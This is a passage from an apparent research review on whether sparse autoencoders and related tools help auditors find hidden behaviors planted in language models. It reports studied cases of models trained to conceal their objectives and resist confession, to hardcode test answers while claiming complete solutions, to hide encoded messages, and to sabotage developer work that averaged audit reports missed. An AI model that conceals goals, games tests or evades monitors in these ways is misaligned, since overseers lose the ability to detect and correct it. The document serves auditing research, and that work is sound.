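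They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates rewritten responses that leave out the confession. In Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), it also learns from the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. KTO suppressed confessions more. Combining the 14 behaviors, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

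The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In every condition, it could chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In 12 of the 13 conditions, it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behavior. The researchers audited each model 16 times in each condition, for a total of 896 audits per condition.

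The agent can make ten guesses without saying which one it believes, so succeeding is easier than strictly identifying the behavior. This should suit a tool that supplies leads, since one good lead can be enough to put the right behavior on the list.

### What the agent saw of the SAE

The SAE tool used Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran each audited model on 50 generic investigation prompts and kept the 50 most active latents at each token. Haiku 4.5 removed latents about syntax and other low-level features, then scored how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme. The researchers discarded tokens that scored below 0.4 and gave the agent the labels of the latents at the remaining tokens.

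The agent could not choose the prompts. The tool also ranked latents only by activity. It did not compare that activity with the original Llama's or give less weight to latents common in ordinary text, so latents active in any chatbot conversation could take up many of the 50 places. The filter for common themes removes noise but could also remove a single revealing latent that appears among unrelated ones.

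### Success overall and by training method

With chat alone, the agent found the planted behavior in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools were all black-box. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of audits with text completion (in which the model continues a piece of raw text), 53.2% with user persona sampling, and 51.6% with prefilling.

These rates are for scaffolded versions of the tools, in which a second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent reads all the results. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat, so much of the benefit came from automating the search.

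SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The strongest white-box tools were activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and steering that pushes the model toward confessing. Each did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. The table shows the average for all five white-box tools, including the SAE, alongside the results for chat alone and for the best black-box tool.

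| How the researchers trained the model | White-box average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points below chat | 82.6% |
| Transcripts, then SFT | About the same as chat, near 34% | Modest gain at most |
| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points below chat | At most 2.1 points above chat |

Text completion's lead came almost entirely from the models trained on documents. The four types of model are equally common, so an overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. Text completion has a model continue raw text, so it is well suited to models that learned their behavior from raw text.

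The models trained on transcripts and then with KTO are a poor test of SAEs specifically, because almost no tool helped on them, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat alone. The models trained on documents and then with SFT are a better test, because they were the easiest to audit and several other tools helped a lot. The SAE still added little on these models.

### Opposition to AI regulation

Sheshadri and colleagues chose one of these easier models to show how an SAE can help. The model is skeptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The tool had returned groups of latents about AI governance, regulatory frameworks and AI safety policy. These led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it found that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields.

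A difference this large would be unusual if the SAE had no effect. If nine successes fell at random among 32 audits, the chance that one or none would fall in the group using chat alone is

$$
\frac{\binom{16}{0}\binom{16}{9}+\binom{16}{1}\binom{16}{8}}{\binom{32}{9}} \approx 0.008
$$

But the researchers picked this case from 56 models. Even if the SAE had no effect on any of them and each gave a similar number of successes, there would be about a 35% chance of at least one difference this large. The improvement on this model is probably real, because the labels match the behavior closely, but the case is much weaker evidence of how often an SAE helps.

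The researchers also used this model, along with 11 others, to develop their tools, and they chose the 0.4 cutoff by testing it on those 12 models. The other tools could have benefited in the same way, and three of them did better than the SAE. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 of 16 audits, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each did so in 15. The case therefore supports the inference premise, since the agent inferred the behavior from latents in half of its attempts, but it counts against the advantage premise.

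### Hardcoded test cases

Another model cheats on programming problems it can't solve. It writes code that returns the expected answers for the test cases and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE gave the agent a directly relevant latent, labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications." The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not find the behavior.

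The labels for AI governance were more useful because they pointed the agent to a subject where almost any question about legislation could reveal the model's bias. A label about programming problems also gives the subject, but a solvable problem would not reveal the cheating. The agent had to think of giving the model an impossible problem and checking whether its code was general, and the label doesn't suggest either step.

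### Why evidence did not lead to success

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran two static tests of their tools, without an investigating agent. In one, a model reads a tool's output and makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. In the other, a model that already knows the behavior judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence for it. The researchers found the tool-to-agent gap by comparing these tests with the full audits, and they give examples of its three causes.

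One reason is that the agent underused some tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often chose opening words the model would probably have written anyway. This applies less to the SAE, because a single request returned the whole list of labels.

A tool can also distract the agent. Petri, an Anthropic program that puts a model through many test scenarios, gave the agent summaries of suspicious conversations. With these summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 with chat alone. Agents that read the summaries questioned the audited model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries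 used their questions to pursue hypotheses taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering models toward honesty was worse, as it made them admit to misbehavior they did not have, and success fell to 22.3%.

Finally, agents sometimes saw the right evidence but misinterpreted it, as with the programming latent. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behavior, but agents mistook it for flattery.

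A tool with no average effect may therefore help in some audits and do harm in others. Suppose that chat alone succeeds at a rate *b*, and that adding a tool rescues a share *r* of the audits that would have failed but spoils a share *s* of those that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

$$
\Delta = r(1-b) - sb
$$

With *b* at 0.355, a tool that turns 10% of failures into successes and 18% of successes into failures has almost no net effect. An auditor could still keep most of the benefit by giving the tool to only some of its agents and pooling their findings.

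If their results were independent, four agents with chat alone would have about a 23% chance of at least one success on the model that opposes AI regulation. Giving two of them the SAE would raise this to 78%, but giving those two scaffolded prefilling instead would raise it above 99%. A stronger case for SAEs would need behaviors that agents found with an SAE and missed with the other tools. AuditBench tests only one added tool at a time, so it doesn't measure what an SAE contributes to an auditor who already has the best black-box tools.

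### Whether AuditBench undersells SAEs

The generic prompts may explain why SAEs didn't help with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. This model behaves normally with everyone else, so prompts that never mention Anthropic may leave the relevant latents inactive. None of the other white-box tools helped either. Scaffolded user persona sampling made the model write messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the document version and 14 of 16 of the transcript version. An SAE might have done better if the agent could have run it on those conversations.

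The prompts can't fully explain the SAE's results, because the activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and the agent couldn't choose them for either tool. On the model that opposes AI regulation, the oracles still produced 14 successes, compared with 8 for the SAE. The oracles read layer 40 and the SAE read layer 50, which may account for part of this difference.

The ranking of latents may be a more serious weakness. OpenAI points out on its alignment blog that the latents whose activation differs most between two models don't necessarily cause the difference in their behavior. It instead ranks latents by attribution, as did the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The AuditBench tool didn't use differences between models, so its ranking could have been better. But attribution needs an output that shows the behavior, which an auditor may not have.

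The agent may also have been too weak. A more capable model might have known what to test after reading the label about programming problems, and Sheshadri and colleagues think further work on their tools would probably improve the results. But a better agent would also make better use of chat and the other tools, so the SAE's relative contribution might not grow. Two later experiments gave SAEs to stronger agents.

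### Descriptions instead of latents

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a list of latents. One language model, the verbalizer *V*, turns the activation **x** into a description *z*. Another, the reconstructor *R*, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimizes

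$$
\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\mathbf{x} - R(z)\|_2^2\right], \qquad z \sim V(\cdot \mid \mathbf{x})
$$

Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of text so that the descriptions are readable prose from the start. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The verbalizer writes sentences, so an auditor doesn't have to guess what a group of labels means. It also isn't limited to a fixed dictionary. But its descriptions often contain false details. When the researchers checked its claims about the text a model was reading, claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true.

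To compare the two tools, they returned to the Anthropic model that secretly exploits reward model biases. They trained an NLA and an SAE on the same layer, just before the middle of the model, using general text without the planted documents. The auditing agent was based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it didn't know about the original auditing game. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models.

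Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data. Adding the SAE did not reliably improve success with any combination of tools. Agents that used it found latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a biased reward model. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar failure with an SAE trained without the planted documents, so using a more capable agent did not make up for the missing latent.

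The comparison somewhat favored the NLA. Because its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, its weights already contained whatever that model had learned from the planted documents. The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study, even in response to general questions. An SAE doesn't inherit the model's knowledge. A developer can reasonably use this advantage of the NLA when auditing its own model, but that advantage may not help with an objective that the model can't put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say an NLA might miss a hidden trigger that a more mechanical method might detect.

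Plain search was again hard to beat when the data contained the answer. Agents that could search only the early training data often found the planted documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not help them. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they wrongly expected to find the cause there and mostly searched that data. The NLA improved these agents' success, but the SAE did not.

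There is still little evidence from other hidden behaviors. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b* applies NLAs to 84 models, made up of the 56 combinations in AuditBench and 28 models that weren't trained against confession. It scores the descriptions with the static tests, so it can't show whether an agent would use them to reach a correct answer.

SAEs still take less compute than NLAs, so researchers might run them over far more text. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

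An SAE can also help confirm a lead from another tool. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An analysis based on SAE features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it had more influence on the model's answer than a feature for the calculator's 92.

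### Comparing what two models write

Many problems don't require access to activations. In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, for example, a language model compared two models' responses about as well as an SAE did. The two methods differed most in how they described what they found. Both found that one Gemini model used more tables, but on a scale from 1 (concrete) to 5 (abstract), the language model's description scored 3.0 and the SAE method's scored 1.33.

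Less abstract descriptions can be more useful. The SAE method showed directly that the same Gemini model used more mathematical notation, which the plain method showed only indirectly. The researchers confirmed the difference by counting responses that contained equations, which made up 11.1% of that model's responses and 5.2% of the other's. They suggest using SAEs to detect small differences and a language model to summarize them. Another method, based on the tokens where two models differed most, also turned up mainly formatting, so the low level of description may be a problem with token-by-token methods and not only with SAEs.

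Sheshadri and colleagues used their models' outputs to find a problem they hadn't planted. A language model checked 11,060 audit transcripts for unexpected behavior and found that some audited models continued past the end of their response and wrote the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO. The cause was an error in the training data. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's response. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

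Output comparisons fail when the outputs contain no sign of the behavior. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model trained to assume a female user had never stated this assumption in its responses to their prompts, few of which gave it an occasion to. They think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed the assumption. In experiments by Cywiński and colleagues, SAE labels did reveal the assumed gender, which supports this, although that auditor already knew to look for gender.

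### Explaining behaviors that nobody planted

Most of these comparisons use planted behaviors. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three white-box tools on behaviors that arose naturally. They explain that it's unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviors carries over to natural ones.

The researchers collected 30 responses to each of many prompts and had a language model pick out unexpected behaviors, such as a coding mistake. An agent then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurred. In one case, a model had apparently made a coding error because two parameters had misleading names, and the agent could test this by renaming them. Each investigation included 5 to 15 such experiments.

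The researchers used the results to test a predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8. It read a transcript and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior. Some predictors could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions compared with reading the transcript alone, and this held for two audited models and for predictors from three model families.

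The tools sometimes supplied useful information. In the coding case, the NLA's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor see that the parameter names caused the behavior. In other cases, the output left out what mattered or misled the predictor. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but it almost never stated that one caused the other.

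This experiment tests explanation, since the predictor knows the behavior from the start. An SAE could still help an auditor notice a behavior that the transcript doesn't show. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that most of their behaviors are simple, while developers often use these tools to study more complicated ones, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The more complicated behaviors may have clearer representations inside the model.

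They still find the result discouraging, because simple behaviors with causes that researchers can check should be an easier test. They also point out that most case studies in developers' system cards don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers generally can't tell how much of a finding came from the interpretability tool.

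## How the planted behaviors were designed, and what that does to the evidence

Most of the evidence on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in audits comes from models that researchers trained to misbehave. This evidence is relevant to real audits only if the planted behaviors are similar enough to the ones people fear (the resemblance premise). Seven common design choices put that similarity in doubt, because each makes another premise of the argument easier to satisfy than it may be in a real audit.

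### Seven design choices

Training a model on documents that describe the behavior helps with coverage and inference. A model trained on thousands of texts about an objective probably forms a concept of it in similar terms, which a latent's label can then match. A model that learns the same behavior from examples or rewards may have no such concept. In AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents, to 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on transcripts.

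The same two premises are more likely to hold when the planted behavior concerns a distinctive topic with a familiar name. A dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to have a latent for AI regulation, and that latent's label is almost the hypothesis itself. Another AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, whatever the topic, and an auditor can see this only by comparing early and late responses.

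The ranking premise is easier to satisfy when a behavior appears on many ordinary prompts, as flattery does, because most searches sum or average activations over a set of prompts. By contrast, one AuditBench model embeds encoded messages about AI welfare in its output only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. An auditor's generic prompts could easily fail to trigger this behavior.

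Most planted behaviors also come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on data concentrated on one behavior. This training can make ranking easier by leaving signs of the topic in the model's activations, even on unrelated text.

Auditors usually know that there is something to find, which helps them because they can keep generating guesses instead of concluding that the model is normal. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's gender, age or race influence the models' answers to medical questions, for example by favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women. Their auditing agent had even more help, because it began with ten answers that showed the bias.

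Access to the training data also helps with inference, but it makes the advantage premise hard to test, because the auditor might have found the planted documents without a latent. Finally, training the dictionary on the planted documents largely guarantees coverage, as in the original 2025 game.

The table shows which of these features each study has.

| Design choice | 2025 game | Open replication | Cywiński and colleagues | AuditBench, documents | AuditBench, transcripts | Wang, Bau and Wallace |
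|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents describe the behavior | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Distinctive, nameable topic | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Some behaviors | Some behaviors | Yes |
| Shows on many ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Gender only | Some behaviors | Some behaviors | No |
| Narrow fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly diluted with chat | Yes | Yes, half ordinary chat | Yes |
| Auditors know something is there | Yes | Knew the answer | Yes, and what kind | Yes | Yes | Yes, with examples |
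| Auditors may search the training data | Some teams | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Dictionary saw the planted documents | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the 2025 game has all seven features, and it also produced the clearest successes for auditors with SAEs. The studies differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much each feature mattered. The best evidence about a single feature is the comparison in which auditing agents failed when their SAE was trained on data without the planted documents.

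The medical models have fewer of these features, and SAE labels helped the agent find the race bias in them. But tools that read activations helped more with some biases than with others. The researchers had also rewritten the SAE's labels using clinical texts, which an auditor could do only after deciding to investigate medicine.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how much a narrow fine-tune can reveal about itself. They compared each fine-tuned model with the model it came from on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted behavior. At the middle layer, they computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five token positions *j*:

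$$
\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)
$$

Here **h**<sub>i,j</sub> is the activation vector at position *j* of passage *i*, and *N* is 10,000. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on relevant text, this average should have carried little information about the topic.

The researchers read the activation difference in two main ways. The first, Patchscope, inserts the difference into the model's activations while the model processes a simple word-repetition prompt, then records which words the model predicts next. The second steers the model with the difference while it answers ordinary requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes from invented documents. Patchscope produced words such as "culinary", and the steered model wrote about cake-baking methods when asked for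 a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its activation difference still produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

Minder and colleagues tested 33 such models, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 received the Patchscope and steering results and could send five prompts to the tuned and original models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without those results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble identifying details, with the first reaching one of the top two grades on 30% of the models and the second on 1%.

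The researchers suspect a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can predict the examples better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's values. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning documents worse, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

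Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, and even one ordinary text for every ten planted documents weakened them substantially. With equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the topic. Training on fewer planted documents also weakened the traces, but both changes made the models learn the false facts less well. This was also true of one small Llama model that lost its traces at the lowest mixing ratio.

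Broader training left much less to find. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none when they compared models before and after general chat training. Models adapted to a wide field, such as biomedical images, showed faint traces that sometimes still revealed the purpose of the training. If a real hidden objective emerged during training on many kinds of data, its traces might therefore be more like these than like the cake model's.

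This method doesn't use an SAE, but it suggests why a dictionary might look better on planted behaviors. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector **δ** to every activation vector **x**. A latent with encoder direction **w** and bias *b* then receives the input

$$
\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) + b = (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}
$$

The last term is the same on every token. If it is large enough, the latent is active whatever the text is about, and a search based on average activation ranks it highly. The auditor would then not need to think of a prompt that triggers the behavior. This is a simplification, since the traces were generally weaker later in the text. The traces also don't guarantee success, because the SAE in AuditBench gave the agent little help even with models trained on documents.

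### The same behavior, planted in different ways

A behavior that appears more often is easier to find, so comparing training methods can be misleading unless the behavior is equally strong in each model. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in small models with about one billion parameters: repeating false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit with seven methods and adjusted the training so that the habit appeared at similar rates across methods.

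How easily interpretability tools exposed the habits still varied widely, and no planting method consistently made them easiest to find. Habits planted by the most realistic method were usually among the hardest. For this method, the researchers altered part of the data in a normal stage of training, in which the model learns to prefer some responses over others, rather than fine-tuning a finished model. They meant this to approximate how an unwanted habit might arise from ordinary training data.

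Habits that a second model learned from the first model's responses were also hard to identify. Activation oracles led an investigator to the right habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in these second models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the invented training data has an unnatural style that makes habits easier to identify in the first models, and that a model trained on the first model's ordinary responses doesn't inherit that style.

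Szablewski and colleagues' results on mixing in ordinary data differ from those of Minder and colleagues. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data made the habit clearly harder to find in two cases, easier in two, and about equally hard in four. The results may differ partly because Minder and colleagues let the planted belief weaken as they added ordinary text, whereas Szablewski and colleagues kept the habits about equally strong. Some of the effect Minder and colleagues found may therefore have come from a weaker behavior rather than better hiding.

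These models could test the resemblance premise for SAEs well, since researchers could compare the same habit planted by realistic and unrealistic methods. But Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of their main results. So their comparison shows that training methods affect several other tools, but not how much they affect SAEs. The models may also be too small to support a sophisticated objective.

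### Why a rare or diffuse behavior may leave no salient latent

A latent can respond perfectly to a behavior and still rank too low for an auditor to read. Suppose the behavior appears on a share *q* of the auditor's prompts, and the latent has activation *a* on those prompts and zero on the rest. Its average activation is

$$
A = qa
$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 5 and that a latent needs an average of 0.5 to get onto the auditor's list. The behavior must then appear on at least 10% of the prompts. If it appears on one prompt in a thousand, the latent averages 0.005, a hundredth of what it needs. With only 50 prompts, there is about a 95% chance that none of them triggers the behavior, in which case the latent is never active.

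Narrow fine-tuning can hide how hard it is to find a behavior with a rare trigger, because it may leave the behavior's topic visible on prompts that don't trigger it. An auditor might then easily find a planted behavior but would see no sign of an accidental one with the same trigger.

A diffuse behavior causes a different problem. Suppose it shifts the activation vector by a total length *s*, spread equally over *m* latent directions at right angles to one another. The shift along each direction is

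$$
s_f = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}
$$

If *s* is 5 and *m* is 100, each direction shifts by only 0.5. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, a latent that otherwise receives no input becomes active only when its feature is stronger than λ/2. If λ/2 is 0.6, all 100 latents stay inactive, even though the dictionary has a latent for every direction. The whole shift then goes into the reconstruction error, which the auditor doesn't read. A method that compares complete activation vectors could still measure the shift of 5, although the auditor might struggle to interpret it.

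It is unknown how often real behaviors are diffuse in this sense. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerge more diffusely.

In an Anthropic auditing game that did not involve SAEs, averaging hid evidence of sabotage. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and tested whether a person working with an automated auditor could tell them from two benign models. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for two of the three saboteurs, its overall report did not mention the sabotage and the average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. The human auditor caught these two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

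An auditor with an SAE could similarly rank latents by their highest activation instead of their average. This would help find rare behaviors but not diffuse ones. It would also produce more false leads, because a latent for almost any topic will activate strongly on some passage.

### False alarms and benign models

The game also shows why auditors need benign models for comparison. The human auditor classified all five models correctly and put the chance that each saboteur was one above 97%. But the benign models raised suspicion too. One gave a clearly false and misleading report when acting as a monitor, and the auditor could not rule out sabotage. If the game had contained only saboteurs, that report would have looked like a successful lead.

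Most tests of SAEs don't include a harmless model as a control. Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, and the agent is not penalized for making nine wrong guesses along with a right one. These audits measure how often the agent finds a behavior that exists, but not how often it would falsely report one in a harmless model.

An auditor of a real model needs both rates. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden behavior and that an audit raises an alarm on half of them. If it also raises an alarm on a share *f* of harmless models, the probability that an alarm is correct is

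$$
P = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + f \times 0.9}
$$

About 74% of alarms are correct when *f* is 2%, but only about 16% are when *f* is 30%. A game in which every model has a hidden behavior gives the same success rate in both cases.

Suspicious latents also occur in harmless models, as Taylor and colleagues found with the original Llama. Further testing can rule out these false leads, but it takes time.

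Two benign models are too few to estimate *f*, because an audit that wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time. The choice of benign models also matters. Those in Anthropic's game behaved worse than the company's released models, and Treutlein and colleagues say that comparing the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have made all three easy to identify. For SAEs, a good control would be a model given the same amount and style of extra training as the audited model, but on harmless material. Any latent that became more active in both models would probably reflect the training method rather than a hidden objective.

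### Replies in defense of planted behaviors

Planted behaviors are also harder to find in some respects than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that models that confess freely are poor substitutes for models that conceal their misalignment, so they trained theirs to resist questioning. A real model might have had no such training and might admit to an accidental habit as soon as someone asked. This point has some force, but resistance to questioning should favor SAEs over conversation, since an SAE doesn't depend on the model's willingness to answer, and the SAE still added little in AuditBench.

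Wang, Bau and Wallace found evidence that planting a behavior may also damage the model in ways that make it harder to read. They reexamined 19 of the models with the harmless habits and found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among their own medical models with the race bias, those that had kept more medical accuracy also revealed more through their written reasoning and through a tool similar to the logit lens. But among models with the gender bias, those that had kept more of their chat ability revealed less through that tool. These are correlations, and none involves SAEs, but they are a reason not to assume that a more realistic model is always harder to audit.

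The same study found almost no readable traces of the planted bias in the activation differences of medical models trained without added chat data. Those models were trained only on which answer to choose, not on documents about the bias. Narrow fine-tuning therefore does not always make its topic obvious. The researchers advise against adding general chat data without a specific reason, because in all six of their comparisons it made the model's reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's. Minder and colleagues instead recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Adding such data can remove one artificial sign of fine-tuning but introduce another.

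Real undesired behaviors may also have topics that people can name, so a clear subject doesn't by itself make a planted behavior unrealistic. The cases outside auditing games suggest this, though the researchers don't make the argument themselves. The toxic persona in GPT-4o and the latents for fictional or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had labels that people could understand, and nobody had chosen those topics to suit a dictionary. But the researchers in both cases already had a suspicion that helped them recognize the relevant latents, and behaviors without a clear subject would have been less likely to produce a publishable finding.

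It can be realistic for auditors to know that something is wrong, though this is also an inference. Developers often start an investigation because a user reports strange behavior or a test goes badly. For that kind of audit, a game without benign models can be a reasonable guide to how well a tool finds the cause. It is a poor guide to routine checks before release, when the auditor must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.
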